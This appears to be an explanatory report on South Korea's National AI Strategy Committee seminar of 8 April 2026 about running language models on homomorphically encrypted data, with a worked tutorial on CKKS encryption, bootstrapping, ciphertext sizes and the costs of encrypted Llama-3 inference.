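# South Korea's April 2026 seminar on homomorphic-encryption language models and AI data protection

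## The seminar of 8 April 2026 and its background

On 8 April 2026, South Korea's National AI Strategy Committee, the presidential committee that sets and coordinates national AI policy, held a seminar on large language models that run on homomorphic encryption and, more broadly, on protecting the data that AI systems use. A large language model is a program that replies to text with text, like those behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Homomorphic encryption scrambles data so that a computer can calculate with it without unscrambling it first. Combining the two could in principle let a person ask an AI service a question without its operator being able to read the question or the answer.

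Officials from South Korea's National Intelligence Service (NIS) and other government agencies attended. The discussion centred on limiting damage by reducing what an intruder gains from stolen data, rather than on keeping intruders out.

Little else about the seminar is public. The available record contains no list of speakers, no names of agencies other than the NIS, no text of any proposal and no decision. The committee approves its plans in plenary sessions, and there is no sign that anyone approved, funded or ordered anything on 8 April. The safest reading is that the committee thought the technology was worth discussing and the NIS was interested enough to attend.

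No source connects the seminar with Claude Mythos, an AI model that the American company Anthropic disclosed on 7 April, the day before. The committee had probably chosen the subject well before then, since it could hardly have assembled several agencies overnight. According to the technology news site DigitalToday, Mythos soon had Korean officials worried about hacking, because AI might now find software flaws that people had missed for a long time. The committee's Security Special Committee gave the model an emergency review at its first regular meeting.

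### The committee

The committee grew out of the National AI Committee. As a presidential candidate, Lee Jae-myung promised to strengthen that body and to lead AI policy personally, and the decree that followed took effect on 4 September 2025. According to the law firm Shin & Kim, in *‘AI 컨트롤타워’ 국가인공지능전략위원회 구성 본격화* (2025), the old committee dealt with major AI policies, research and investment strategy, infrastructure such as data centres, and regulation. The decree added drafting a national vision and long-term strategy, coordinating AI policy between ministries, and checking whether ministries meet their commitments. Shin & Kim expected the committee to move from giving advice to setting strategy.

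Membership rose from 45 to 50, the number of vice chairs rose from one to three, and the civilian vice chair became a full-time post. The decree also added the ministers of defence, health and welfare, environment, labour, and small business. The defence and health ministries are relevant to the seminar because they handle some of the records that a government would be least willing to enter into a commercial chatbot.

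The President chairs the committee, as Kim (2025), in *Korea's National AI Strategy*, sets out. Day-to-day leadership falls to the standing vice chair, and in the spring of 2026 that was Lim Moon-young, whom DigitalToday quoted in that role. Lim no longer holds the post. By 31 August Nam (2026), in *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*, was reporting on Ha Jung-woo as the new standing vice chair. (Nam's article calls the body the Presidential Council on National Artificial Intelligence Strategy. It is the same committee under another English name.)

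At first the committee's only legal basis was the decree. It became a statutory body in January 2026, when the AI Basic Act took effect. A few months later, DigitalToday reported that it had ten subcommittees, two special committees and a task force, and had held about 300 subcommittee meetings but only two plenary sessions. Most of the committee's work therefore takes place in small meetings that attract little press, which may partly explain why there is so little record of the April seminar.

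The second of those plenaries, on 25 February 2026, approved the national AI action plan for 2026 to 2028, *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), under which the committee was working in April. The committee issued the plan jointly with the Ministry of Science and ICT. Its three broad aims are an ecosystem for AI innovation, the spread of AI through the whole country, and a Korean contribution to a global "AI basic society". Under these aims are twelve strategic fields, from computing infrastructure and talent to defence and culture, none of which has data security in its name. According to DigitalToday's *National AI Strategy Committee releases 8 months of results*, the plan contains 99 action items and 326 policy recommendations, and followed more than 100 meetings and 559 public comments.

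Much of the plan concerns access to data. According to DigitalToday, the committee wants to improve data quality through a national data platform, increase data sharing for AI, and overhaul the rules on using personal and industrial data. That spring the committee also met four companies involved in building a Korean foundation model, a large general-purpose model on which others can build products. LG AI Research asked for looser rules on data use. SK Telecom, which suffered one of the big hacks of 2025, asked for more specialised data and a solution to the licensing problems around public data.

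This plausibly explains how the seminar fits into the committee's work, though nobody has said so on record. The government wants AI systems to process more personal and industrial data, a year after a series of large data thefts, so it has an obvious use for a technique that promises to compute on data without exposing it. The technique may not fully deliver on that promise in real systems.

### The National Intelligence Service

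The NIS is a spy agency that also oversees cybersecurity in public institutions, which in many countries is the job of a civilian body. In August 2025 it briefed about 800 information-security officials from state and public institutions on the safe use of AI, according to MLex's *South Korea's spy agency convenes AI security officials from public institutions* (2025).

The committee's own security work follows the same division of labour. At its February plenary, the committee set up a trial of a system through which outside hackers can report security flaws. The Ministry of Science and ICT and the NIS lead the trial jointly, DigitalToday reported in *South Korea finalises AI action plan to advance into global top three*. The ministry handles the private sector and the NIS the public sector, according to DigitalToday's *National AI Strategy Committee holds seminar on vulnerability reporting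 and remediation system*, which covers a different seminar, held in June.

The NIS's attendance on 8 April is more informative than most other agencies' would have been. A ministry or public hospital that wanted to run a language model on encrypted records would have to satisfy the NIS. As an intelligence agency, the NIS also has a professional interest in being able to read what other people encrypt. It is not known whether its officials raised either point at the seminar.

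The NIS has been part of the government's discussions of AI security since before the committee existed in its present form. The Presidential Office listed seven agencies at a meeting on AI threats in March 2025:

- the NIS
- the Ministry of Science and ICT
- the Ministry of Foreign Affairs
- the Ministry of National Defense
- the Ministry of the Interior and Safety
- the Personal Information Protection Commission
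- the Presidential Committee on the Digital Platform Government

The list is not evidence of who attended the seminar a year later, though it would be reasonable to expect some of the same people.

### A year of break-ins

Six weeks before the seminar, the committee described the threat in a roadmap for reporting, repairing and disclosing security flaws, *보안 취약점 신고·조치·공개 제도(CVD/VDP) 도입 로드맵* (2026). It used figures from the Korea Internet & Security Agency, the public body that handles private-sector cyber incidents, which counted 1,887 incidents in 2024 and 2,383 in 2025, a rise of about 26 per cent. The committee also named the large cases of 2025, which hit the mobile carriers SK Telecom in April and KT in September, and the online retailer Coupang in November. In October the interior ministry acknowledged that hackers had also got into the government's administrative network.

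These totals are a rough guide at best. They count incidents, not stolen records, so a break-in at a small firm counts as much as the one at SK Telecom. A rise can also reflect better reporting. The roadmap's named cases are probably more informative for a seminar about limiting damage, because in each a large and presumably well-funded organisation failed to keep intruders out.

President Lee told the cabinet on 2 December 2025 that the country needed a new digital security regime for both the public and private sectors, on the scale of a "paradigm shift". In the roadmap, the committee blamed the existing system of certificates and audits, which relies on one-off inspections, often once a year, while attackers work all year round. It proposed having ethical hackers look for flaws continuously. The roadmap's subtitle announces a move from after-the-fact response to prevention.

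The seminar addressed the other half of the problem, which is limiting the damage when data is stolen. Prevention depends on finding security holes before a thief does. Damage limitation assumes that some holes will stay open and aims to reduce the value of what a thief takes. The two approaches are compatible, and a sensible government would pay for both, but they call for different technology. Encryption is the classic tool for limiting damage, but the ordinary form stops working in some situations, which is why the committee would look at an unusual one.

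### Plaintext, ciphertext and the three states of data

Readable data is called plaintext. A cipher turns it into ciphertext, which looks like random noise, with the help of a key, a long number that works somewhat like a password. If *m* is the plaintext, *k* the key and *c* the ciphertext, then encryption and decryption are a pair of operations that undo each other:

*c* = Enc(*k*, *m*) and *m* = Dec(*k*, *c*)

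Many encryption systems use the same key to encrypt and decrypt. Public-key systems use a public key, which anyone may use to encrypt, and a secret key, which decrypts. The party with the secret key is called the key holder. Stolen ciphertext is almost useless to a thief who doesn't also have the key to decrypt it, so the protection depends on how well the two are kept apart.

Data can be stored on a disk, in transit over a network, or in use by a program that is computing on it. Ordinary encryption protects stored and transmitted data well. Phones and company servers encrypt their disks, and the padlock in a web browser means that the connection is encrypted.

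Data in use is different, and a language model is a good example. The model works by predicting the next word. Lim Heui-seok's Korea University lecture slides, *AI should be Handmaid of Human and Business* (2026), illustrate this with an unfinished Korean sentence that means roughly "Yesterday I … rice". Korean puts the verb last, so the model has to predict a verb such as "ate" or "bought". It adds that word to the text, then predicts the next word from the longer text, and repeats this until the answer is complete. All of this is arithmetic. The program converts the text into numbers and combines them with the model's weights (billions of numbers fixed during training) to calculate a score for every possible next word.

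A prompt is the text a user submits, including the question and any attached document, which in an office is usually the sensitive part. Suppose a hospital clerk asks a commercial model to summarise a patient's file. The file is encrypted on the hospital's disk. The clerk's computer decrypts it, and the browser encrypts it again to send it to the AI company. The company's server then decrypts it, because the model needs the actual words. The patient's history stays in the server's memory as plaintext while the model works on its answer. The server encrypts the answer before sending it back. Copies of the prompt may remain in the company's logs.

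The server cannot skip the decryption step, because a good ordinary cipher destroys every usable relation between plaintext and ciphertext. Any relation that survived would help an attacker. If 2 and 3 encrypt to 7,194 and 4,058, a server can add the ciphertexts to get 11,252, but decrypting that sum will give a result unrelated to 5. A language model that received such ciphertext would have only noise from which to predict the next word. DigitalToday also noted that existing methods require a company to decrypt data in order to use it, in March 2026, when the mobile carrier LG Uplus announced a trial of homomorphic encryption with the Korean company CryptoLab. CryptoLab likewise distinguishes protection during storage and transmission from the gap at the "computational stage" in an announcement carried by Venture Square, *Cryptolab Receives Minister of Defense Award for 'Encryption RAG'*.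 The company sells technology to close that gap, but its description of the gap is uncontroversial.

The Korea University presentation *입·출력 비공개 방식의 대규모 언어모델 학습 및 추론 기술* (Yun, 2026), on language models with hidden inputs and outputs, describes who could read the clerk's prompt. An eavesdropper can intercept it in transit if the encrypted connection is misconfigured. An intruder or a dishonest employee can take it from the server's logs, a copy of its disk or data held for training, for example after stealing a key or gaining administrator rights. The company itself needs no break-in to read the prompt, keep it for years in its operating logs and reuse it to train later models.

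Only the eavesdropper needs encryption in transit to fail. The company reads the prompt even when ordinary encryption works as intended, because its server has to read it. Encryption protects only partly against an intruder on the server. Disk encryption protects the data if someone steals the disk, but a running server needs access to its keys, so an intruder with administrator rights can usually get the server to decrypt the data.

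## How homomorphic encryption computes on data it cannot read

Unlike ordinary encryption, homomorphic encryption is designed to keep a usable relation between ciphertexts and their plaintexts. Certain arithmetic on the ciphertexts produces an encrypted result, which decrypts to the answer the same arithmetic would give on the plaintexts. Anyone can do the arithmetic, but only the key holder can read the answer.

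### Definition and types

A homomorphic scheme adds a third operation, Eval, to the Enc and Dec of any cipher. Suppose that *c*₁ to *c*ₙ are encryptions of *m*₁ to *m*ₙ, that *k* is the secret key, and that *f* is a function the scheme supports. Then

Dec(*k*, Eval(*f*, *c*₁, …, *c*ₙ)) = *f*(*m*₁, …, *m*ₙ)

and Eval works without *k*. Cryptographers also require the output of Eval to stay short, however long the computation is. Otherwise a server could satisfy the equation by returning the input ciphertexts with a note telling the key holder to decrypt them and work out *f* at home.

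Lee and Paek (2024), in *Homomorphic Encryption for Securing Cyber Physical Systems*, divide homomorphic encryption schemes into three types by the functions they support. A partially homomorphic scheme can add or multiply, but not both. A somewhat homomorphic scheme can do both, but only a limited number of times. A fully homomorphic scheme can do both without limit.

RSA, a well-known public-key system from the 1970s, is partially homomorphic. It encrypts a number by raising it to a fixed power and keeping the remainder after division by another fixed number. With a power of 3 and a divisor of 33, the number 2 encrypts to 8 and the number 3 to 27. Multiplying the ciphertexts gives 216, which leaves a remainder of 18, and 18 is also the encryption of 6, the product of 2 and 3. Attackers could exploit this relation, so real RSA software destroys it by adding random padding before encryption.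 *A Survey of Fully Homomorphic Encryption* pairs RSA with Paillier's scheme, in which multiplying two ciphertexts gives an encryption of the sum. Paillier's scheme would be enough to total a column of encrypted salaries.

A language model has to multiply encrypted numbers by each other as well as add them. These two operations are enough for any computation, because on single bits multiplication is the logical AND and addition modulo 2 is the exclusive OR. Engineers can build any digital circuit from those two gates and a constant 1.

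### From Gentry to CKKS

Cryptographers proposed computing on encrypted data in 1978, but for three decades nobody knew how to build a fully homomorphic scheme. Craig Gentry described the first in *Fully homomorphic encryption using ideal lattices* (2009). He started with a scheme that could do a limited amount of arithmetic before random errors corrupted the result. His technique, bootstrapping, reduces the error in a ciphertext partway through by running the scheme's own decryption procedure on encrypted data. A scheme that can handle its own decryption, plus a little more, can therefore handle any computation.

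Early versions were very slow. Gentry and Shai Halevi's implementation needed about 30 minutes for each operation on a single bit, according to LIMSWiki's *Homomorphic encryption*. Adding two 32-bit numbers takes about 150 bit operations, so one addition would have taken about three days.

Faster schemes for different kinds of data followed. Lee and Paek list BGV and BFV, both from 2012, for whole numbers, TFHE (2016) for single bits, and CKKS (2017) for real numbers. CKKS is named after Jung Hee Cheon, Andrey Kim, Miran Kim and Yongsoo Song, who developed it at Seoul National University. According to Song's *Introduction to CKKS*, a bootstrapping method for it came out in 2018. Language models use real numbers that programmers already round aggressively to save memory, so CKKS is the natural scheme for them.

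### A toy example

A scheme with tiny numbers shows how any of this is possible. All its arithmetic is modulo 1,000, which means that only the remainder after division by 1,000 counts, so 1,163 becomes 163 and −499 becomes 501. The key holder picks a secret number, 7. To encrypt a message *m*, the key holder also picks a random number *a* and a small random error *e*, and computes

*b* = 7*a* + 100*m* + *e* (modulo 1,000)

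The ciphertext is the pair (*a*, *b*). The term 7*a* hides the message because nobody can subtract it without knowing the 7. The factor of 100, called the scale, separates the message from the error, which cryptographers call noise.

The message 3, with random number 123 and noise 2, gives 861 + 300 + 2 = 1,163 and the ciphertext (123, 163). The message 2, with random number 45 and noise −1, gives 315 + 200 − 1 = 514 and the ciphertext (45, 514).

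A server that knows neither the secret nor the messages can add the two pairs part by part, which gives (168, 677). The key holder decrypts this by subtracting 7 times the first part from the second:

677 − 7 × 168 = −499 = 501 (modulo 1,000)

Dividing by the scale gives 5.01, which rounds to 5, the sum of 3 and 2. The method works because 7 × 168 equals the sum of the two amounts that hid the original messages.

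The server can also multiply a ciphertext by a number it knows. Tripling (123, 163) gives (369, 489), which decrypts to 906 and rounds to 9. Much of a language model's computation is this kind of multiplication, because the company running the server knows the model's weights even though it can't read the prompt.

The noise accumulates as the server computes. The stray 1 in 501 is the sum of the two original errors, 2 and −1, and the stray 6 in 906 is the first error tripled. Rounding removes the noise as long as it totals less than 50. If the server adds 26 encryptions of 0, each with noise 2, the total noise is 52 and the key holder decrypts the sum as 1. The server could not tell from the ciphertext that the answer was wrong.

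Numbers this small offer no security. An attacker might know that (123, 163) encrypts 3 and that the noise is at most 2 in either direction. A program can try all 1,000 possible secrets almost instantly, and only 7, 194, 381, 568 and 755 fit. If the attacker also knows that (45, 514) encrypts 2, only 7 is left. Without the noise, simple algebra would have revealed the secret from the first pair alone. With noise and a secret made of tens of thousands of numbers, recovering the secret becomes a lattice problem, and nobody knows a practical way to solve one of that size.

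### Packing many numbers into one ciphertext

CKKS has the same structure as the toy scheme, with much larger parts. Köstler and Guimarães (2026), in *TUTTI*, write its decryption rule as

*b* + *a* · *s* = *m* + *e* (modulo *q*)

where *s* is the secret. (CKKS adds where the toy subtracts, which is only a difference in sign convention.) Each letter except *q* now stands for a polynomial, an expression such as 3 + 2*X* + 5*X*², with *N* coefficients. *N* is the ring dimension, often 65,536. The modulus *q* may be 1,500 bits long, or about 450 decimal digits. The coefficients of the secret are usually −1, 0 or 1, and there are far too many combinations for anyone to try them all.

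CKKS also handles noise differently. The toy scheme removes the error by rounding 5.01 to 5, while CKKS returns 5.01 and treats the extra 0.01 as ordinary calculation error, like the rounding error in a pocket calculator. This let the designers drop the machinery that exact schemes need to separate the message from the noise, but it makes the answers only approximate.

Polynomials let one ciphertext hold many numbers. Suppose we want to store 3 and 5. The polynomial 3 + 2*X* equals 3 when *X* is 0 and 5 when *X* is 1. The polynomial 2 + 2*X* stores 2 and 4 in the same way. The product of the two polynomials is 6 + 10*X* + 4*X*², which equals 6 at 0 and 20 at 1. One multiplication has therefore produced both 3 × 2 and 5 × 4.

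CKKS does this at *N*/2 points, all of them complex numbers at which *X*ᴺ equals −1. After a multiplication, the server can therefore replace *X*ᴺ with −1, which brings the polynomial back to *N* coefficients without changing the stored values. With *N* = 65,536, there are 32,768 storage places, called slots, and a single operation on the ciphertext acts on all of them at once.

The server needs only a few such operations. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (2026), which applies CKKS to one of Meta's language models, uses addition, multiplication by known numbers, multiplication of two ciphertexts, and rotation. Rotation shifts all the numbers in a ciphertext by a fixed count of slots. Without it, the server could not combine a number in slot 1 with a number in slot 2, so it could not even add up the contents of a single ciphertext.

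### Multiplication and the limit on levels

Multiplying two ciphertexts takes more work than adding them. If we multiply out two copies of the toy's decryption rule, *b* − *as*, we get

(*b*₁ − *a*₁*s*)(*b*₂ − *a*₂*s*) = *b*₁*b*₂ − (*a*₁*b*₂ + *a*₂*b*₁)*s* + *a*₁*a*₂*s*²

The server can calculate *b*₁*b*₂, *a*₁*b*₂ + *a*₂*b*₁ and *a*₁*a*₂ without the secret. The toy's modulus of 1,000 is too small for the result, so let it be 1,000,000 instead. The encryptions of 3 and 2 are then (123, 1163) and (45, 514), and the server's three numbers are 597,782, 115,557 and 5,535. The key holder computes

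597,782 − 7 × 115,557 + 49 × 5,535 = 60,098

Both messages had a scale of 100, so their product has a scale of 10,000. The answer is 6.0098, close enough to 3 × 2.

The new ciphertext has three parts, and multiplying it by another like it would give five. Relinearisation brings it back to two. The key holder gives the server a relinearisation key in advance, which is an encryption of *s*² under *s*. The server multiplies this key by *a*₁*a*₂ to get an ordinary two-part encryption of the last term, then adds it to the rest. On its own, this step would also multiply the noise in the key by *a*₁*a*₂, which can be enormous. To prevent this, the key holder usually makes the key with a larger modulus, *P* times *q*, and the server divides by *P* afterwards, which removes most of the extra noise. Rotation needs a similar key.

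To bring the scale back to 100, the server rescales the ciphertext by dividing both parts by 100 and rounding them. This turns 60,098 modulo 1,000,000 into about 601 modulo 10,000, which represents an answer of about 6.01. Without rescaling, the number of digits in the scale would roughly double with every multiplication and exceed 2,000 after ten in a row. Ten multiplications with rescaling use up only 20 digits of the modulus.

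Multiplications use up the modulus, and the server can't restore it by ordinary arithmetic. If the server multiplied the encrypted 6 by another encrypted 2, the result would be about 120,000, which no longer fits into a modulus of 10,000. The toy scheme therefore allows only one multiplication. Starting with a modulus of 100,000,000 would allow two.

Cryptographers call each such step a level. Only multiplications that depend on one another add levels, so a server can multiply eight numbers in three levels by multiplying them in pairs, then multiplying the results in pairs until one number remains. A computation as long as a language model's still runs out of levels eventually.

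### Bootstrapping

A server that has run out of levels can send the ciphertext back to the key holder, who decrypts it, encrypts it again and returns it. Some private neural-network systems do this, according to Köstler and Guimarães, but it requires the key holder to stay online and do part of the work. Bootstrapping lets the server refresh the ciphertext itself, using an encrypted copy of the secret key.

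The server first treats the old ciphertext as if it belonged to a much larger modulus. This creates room for more multiplications, but decryption no longer discards multiples of the old modulus, so the plaintext becomes the message plus some unknown multiple of that modulus. If the old modulus was 1,000 and the message is 20, for example, the plaintext might now be 3,020, and the server has to remove the 3,000 without seeing it.

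Taking a remainder is easy on readable numbers, but the server can't do it directly on encrypted ones because it is not a sum or a product. The conventional solution uses a sine wave that repeats every 1,000. The wave has the same height at 3,020 as at 20, and near zero it is almost a straight line. Suitably scaled, it returns about 19.95 for 3,020, close to the exact remainder of 20. The server can't calculate a sine directly, so it uses a polynomial that closely follows the wave, which takes many multiplications in a row to evaluate. Before this step, the server has to move the coefficients of the polynomial that encodes the data into slots, and it has to move the results back at some point.

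These steps all use up levels, so bootstrapping consumes many of the levels it restores. According to *High Throughput Meets Low Latency* (2026), the levels left for useful work are the total minus those used to move numbers into slots, take the remainder and move them back. *Security Guidelines for Implementing Homomorphic Encryption*, by Bossuat, Cammarota and colleagues, gives two worked sets of parameters with 32,768 slots. Bootstrapping uses 19 levels in each, leaving 10 in one set and 6 in the other.

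Bootstrapping also reduces precision. The average error afterward is about 1 part in 61,000 in the set with 10 levels left, and about 1 in 4,000 in the other. Errors of this size are probably tolerable for many neural-network calculations, but they can build up in a long computation, which may involve bootstrapping many times.

Bootstrapping is also slow. Köstler and Guimarães report that conventional bootstrapping of 32,768 numbers takes about nine seconds on a single processor core and 1.09 seconds on 32 cores, so 32 times the hardware makes it only about eight times faster. Their own method, TUTTI, splits the work up better. With 192 threads, it refreshes 4,096 numbers in 46 to 83.4 milliseconds and restores between one and nine levels, depending on the settings. With 32 threads, it refreshes a single number in 4.6 milliseconds. This is much faster than in the early days, when an operation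 on one bit took half an hour, but an unencrypted computation has no equivalent step.

### The size of a ciphertext

A CKKS ciphertext consists of two polynomials with *N* coefficients each, and every coefficient takes as many bits as the modulus. With a ring dimension of 65,536 and a 1,500-bit modulus, that comes to

2 × 65,536 × 1,500 ÷ 8 = 24,576,000 bytes

or about 24.6 MB. The 32,768 numbers inside would fill 131 kB as ordinary 4-byte values, so encryption has made them almost 190 times larger. A short prompt that filled only a few of the slots would still take up 24.6 MB.

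That ratio depends only on the length of the modulus, because doubling the ring dimension doubles both the size of the ciphertext and the number of slots. As the server uses up levels, the modulus gets shorter and the ciphertext shrinks, to slightly under 1 MB at a final modulus of 60 bits. The encrypted answer returned to the key holder can therefore be much smaller than the encrypted prompt.

A 1,500-bit modulus is realistic. One of the example parameter sets from Bossuat and colleagues has a final modulus of 60 bits and 25 levels of about 58 bits each, for a published total of 1,511 bits. Nineteen of those levels are for bootstrapping, so most of a fresh ciphertext's size is needed to refresh it later.

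A longer modulus makes the encryption easier to break unless the ring dimension grows with it. Bossuat and colleagues calculate the maximum modulus length for each dimension. HomomorphicEncryption.org, a standards community, describes their tables in its *Security Guidelines* as more up to date than the ones it adopted in 2018. The limits for secrets with coefficients of −1, 0 and 1 are as follows.

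| Security level | Longest modulus at dimension 65,536 | Longest modulus at dimension 131,072 |
|---|---|---|
| 128 bits | 1,747 bits | 3,523 bits |
| 192 bits | 1,199 bits | 2,411 bits |
| 256 bits | 929 bits | 1,866 bits |

A security level of 128 bits means that breaking the encryption should take at least as much work as searching through all 2¹²⁸ keys of a conventional cipher. At this level, the ciphertext modulus and the extra factor *P* can total at most 1,747 bits. A 1,500-bit modulus therefore leaves 247 bits for *P*, which is workable, since the 1,511-bit example uses 180. Taekyung Kim ran the same estimating software and got nearly the same limit for this dimension, 1,750 bits. Kim describes the dimension as the de facto default at CryptoLab, the Korean company in LG Uplus's trial.

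The same modulus does not provide 192-bit security. An agency that required that security level would have to either double the dimension, which would increase each ciphertext to 49 MB, or use fewer multiplicative levels.

The table doesn't cover sparse secrets, in which nearly all the coefficients are 0, though many implementations use them to speed up bootstrapping. Sparse secrets are open to additional attacks, and Bossuat and colleagues left them out because their software could not estimate all of those attacks. Kim notes that CryptoLab's default doesn't use an ordinary secret of −1s, 0s and 1s either, so the 1,747-bit limit can't be assumed to apply to it. The table also assumes that attackers have no quantum computer. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a quantum attack that Anthropic published in November 2026 gains more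 as the ring dimension grows, although Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, finds no practical attack.

### What the key holder and the server can read

In the hospital example, the hospital should be the key holder. Its computer generates and keeps the secret key, and also generates a public key for encrypting and a set of evaluation keys that let the server relinearise, rotate and bootstrap. The evaluation keys contain the secret only in encrypted form, so the hospital can give them to the server. For the example with the 1,511-bit modulus, Bossuat and colleagues' formula gives about 83 MB for one evaluation key, and the server needs a separate key for each distance by which it may rotate the slots.

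The clerk's computer turns the patient's file into numbers, encrypts them and sends the ciphertexts to the AI company's server. The server runs its program on the ciphertexts and sends back an encrypted answer. The clerk's computer then decrypts the answer. The company handles the prompt, every intermediate result and the answer only as ciphertext. It can read its own program and the model's weights, and it knows who sent the request, when, and how many ciphertexts arrived. The hospital never needs to see the weights.

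Because the server's operator can't read intermediate results, the program can't use them to choose its next step. An ordinary program might stop as soon as a total passes 100. If the total is encrypted, the program can't detect when that happens, so it has to either run a fixed number of steps or calculate both possible continuations and combine them with an encrypted 0 or 1 that selects the right one.

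The encryption also does not show whether the server did the work correctly. Lee and Paek note that homomorphic encryption by itself protects data's confidentiality but not its integrity. In the toy scheme, an intruder who changes (123, 163) to (123, 263) turns the encrypted 3 into a 4 without learning either number, and the key holder will decrypt the 4 without noticing the change.

Homomorphic encryption does not restrict who can hold the keys. A company could generate the keys itself, store them with its customers' ciphertexts and still describe its service as homomorphically encrypted. An intruder who stole both could decrypt the customers' data.

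## Running a language model on encrypted text

"A language model built on homomorphic encryption" can mean several things, depending on what the encryption covers.

Most researchers encrypt the prompt and leave the model readable, as in the hospital example. This protects the hospital from the AI company, its employees and anyone who breaks into the server, but an intruder could still copy the company's model weights. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025) assumes this arrangement and lists what it leaves exposed, including the lengths of the prompt and answer and which model the customer is using.

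A model's owner may also want to hide the weights, for example from a company whose server it rents. The survey *On Protecting the Data Privacy of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) describes homomorphic encryption with both the weights and the input encrypted. This is simplest when the model and the prompts belong to the same organisation, because a standard scheme can't combine ciphertexts made with different secret keys. It is also slower than encrypting only the input, because every multiplication by a weight becomes a multiplication of two ciphertexts.

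Encrypted fine-tuning protects training data. Fine-tuning adjusts a finished model's weights with further examples, such as a hospital's reports. If the hospital encrypts the examples, the company can do the training without reading them. The adjustments are encrypted too, so nobody can use the adjusted model without the hospital's key. Rho, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a small model this way in *Encryption-Friendly LLM Architecture*, presented in 2025. They used LoRA, a common technique that trains a small set of additions to the original weights without changing them. The original weights can then stay unencrypted, so most of the multiplications need less computation. *Felid* (2026) is a newer design for the same task.

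Nobody has said publicly which arrangement the April seminar discussed. Encrypted prompts with an unencrypted model seems most likely, since most published measurements cover that arrangement.

### One layer, step by step

Many recent experiments use Llama-3-8B, a model with about 8 billion weights that Meta released in 2024. Before encrypting anything, the hospital's computer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up each token in a table that lists 4,096 numbers for it, a step called embedding. *Private LLM Inference with Homomorphic Encryption* (Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi, 2026) explains that researchers leave this step to the user's computer because encryption makes table lookups awkward. The company therefore has to give its customers the table. A prompt of 128 tokens, or roughly 100 English words, becomes 524,288 numbers, which fill 16 ciphertexts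 with 32,768 slots each.

The server passes these numbers through 32 layers of the same design. Each layer begins with normalisation, which divides each token's numbers by their typical size to keep them within bounds. The server then multiplies the result by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value for every token. Attention scores each token's query against its own key and the keys of earlier tokens. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1. The server then averages the values, weighted by these shares, so information about a patient's name can reach a pronoun later in the text.

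The feed-forward network comes after another matrix product and another normalisation. It expands each token's 4,096 numbers to 14,336, applies a function called SiLU, and shrinks the result back to 4,096.

Themis is the system Fan, Chen and colleagues developed for running Llama 3 with CKKS. They report how long each part of one middle layer took with a 128-token prompt on a single Nvidia H100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU).

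| Part of the layer | What CKKS can do directly | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation (twice) | Squares and sums; the division by a square root needs a polynomial | 0.49 |
| Queries, keys and values | Everything: ciphertexts times readable weights | 1.09 |
| Scores, softmax and averaging | Products of two ciphertexts; softmax needs polynomials | 1.40 |
| Attention output | Everything: ciphertexts times readable weights | 0.24 |
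| Feed-forward network | Ciphertexts times readable weights; SiLU needs a polynomial | 4.32 |
| Moving numbers between layouts | Everything | 1.27 |
| Bootstrapping | | 2.30 |
| Whole layer | | 11.12 |

Multiplying a ciphertext by a known weight is one of the fastest operations in CKKS, but each layer's feed-forward network has about 176 million weights. *MOAI* (2026) reports the same pattern for a one-token prompt. The feed-forward matrix products took about 18 of the 24 seconds per layer, averaged over a batch, and SiLU took 0.8 seconds.

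The server also has to convert readable weights into polynomials before it can multiply ciphertexts by them. Themis first tried a layout from THOR, an earlier system for a smaller model. With that layout, each layer needed 425,984 polynomials, and preparing them took 28 of the 44 seconds spent on matrix products. Themis now arranges the numbers so the server can reuse each polynomial, which helped cut the time for all 32 layers from 1,652 seconds to 366.

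### Replacing a curve with a polynomial

Softmax, normalisation and SiLU involve exponentials, divisions and square roots, but the server can only add and multiply. It therefore calculates a polynomial that stays close to the right answer. For the exponential in softmax, Lim and colleagues give the approximation

*e*ˣ ≈ (1 + *x*/*n*)ⁿ

where *n* is a power of 2. If *x* is −1 and *n* is 8, this is (1 − 1/8)⁸, or 0.875 to the 8th power. The server can calculate it by squaring three times:

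0.875 → 0.766 → 0.586 → 0.344

The correct answer is 0.368, so the result is about 7 per cent too low. Each squaring uses one level. The division by 8 need not use another, because the server can combine it with an earlier multiplication by a known number. A larger *n* makes the result more accurate but uses more levels.

| *n* | Squarings, and so levels | Result for *e*⁻¹ | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
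| 8 | 3 | 0.3436 | 0.0243 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.3561 | 0.0118 |
| 128 | 7 | 0.3664 | 0.0014 |
| 256 | 8 | 0.3672 | 0.0007 |

Each extra level roughly halves the error. Lim and colleagues say 7 or 8 squarings are typical. That is a lot for the two parameter sets from Bossuat and colleagues, where bootstrapping leaves only 10 and 6 levels for useful work.

Softmax then has to divide each exponential by their sum. Suppose a token has just two scores, 0 and −1. Their exponentials are 1 and, with three squarings, 0.344, which add up to 1.344. Newton's method finds 1/1.344 without dividing. It starts from a guess *y* and repeatedly replaces it with *y*(2 − 1.344*y*):

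0.5 → 0.664 → 0.735 → 0.744

The shares come out as 0.744 and 0.256, while the exact softmax gives 0.731 and 0.269. The exponential used three levels. The division used five, because its first round needs one level and each later round needs two. Multiplying by the reciprocal at the end uses one more, so this crude softmax uses nine levels in total.

*Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026), by a team from CryptoLab and Seoul National University, lowers the number of levels to eight. Its method divides the scores by 4, so that a polynomial of degree 15 fits the exponential well. Evaluating a polynomial of degree *d* takes log₂(*d* + 1) levels, rounded up, so degree 15 takes four. The server then undoes the division in two rounds of two levels each, squaring the shares and rescaling them to add up to 1 in each round. Calculating the rescaling factors takes a polynomial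 of degree 128, but there is only one factor per row of scores, so the server can calculate them in a few separate ciphertexts, where bootstrapping takes much less computation.

Every such polynomial is accurate only over a limited range. With *n* = 8 and *x* = −16, the approximation above gives (1 − 2)⁸, which is 1, but the right answer is about 0.0000001. The server can't read the encrypted −16, so it would continue with the wrong number.

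This is a problem for language models because a few of their internal numbers are far larger than the rest. Park and colleagues found inputs to the normalisation step as large as 2,244. They reduced the maximum to 7.65 by putting a few fixed, public tokens in front of every prompt. They also multiplied the weights by rotation matrices, which spread a large value over many positions without changing the model's output.

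Themis uses rotations too. It sets the range of each polynomial from sample texts and adds a 20 per cent margin, but some prompts may still fall outside that range, according to the paper. The samples were English encyclopaedia articles and web pages, so a Korean medical file could plausibly produce larger values.

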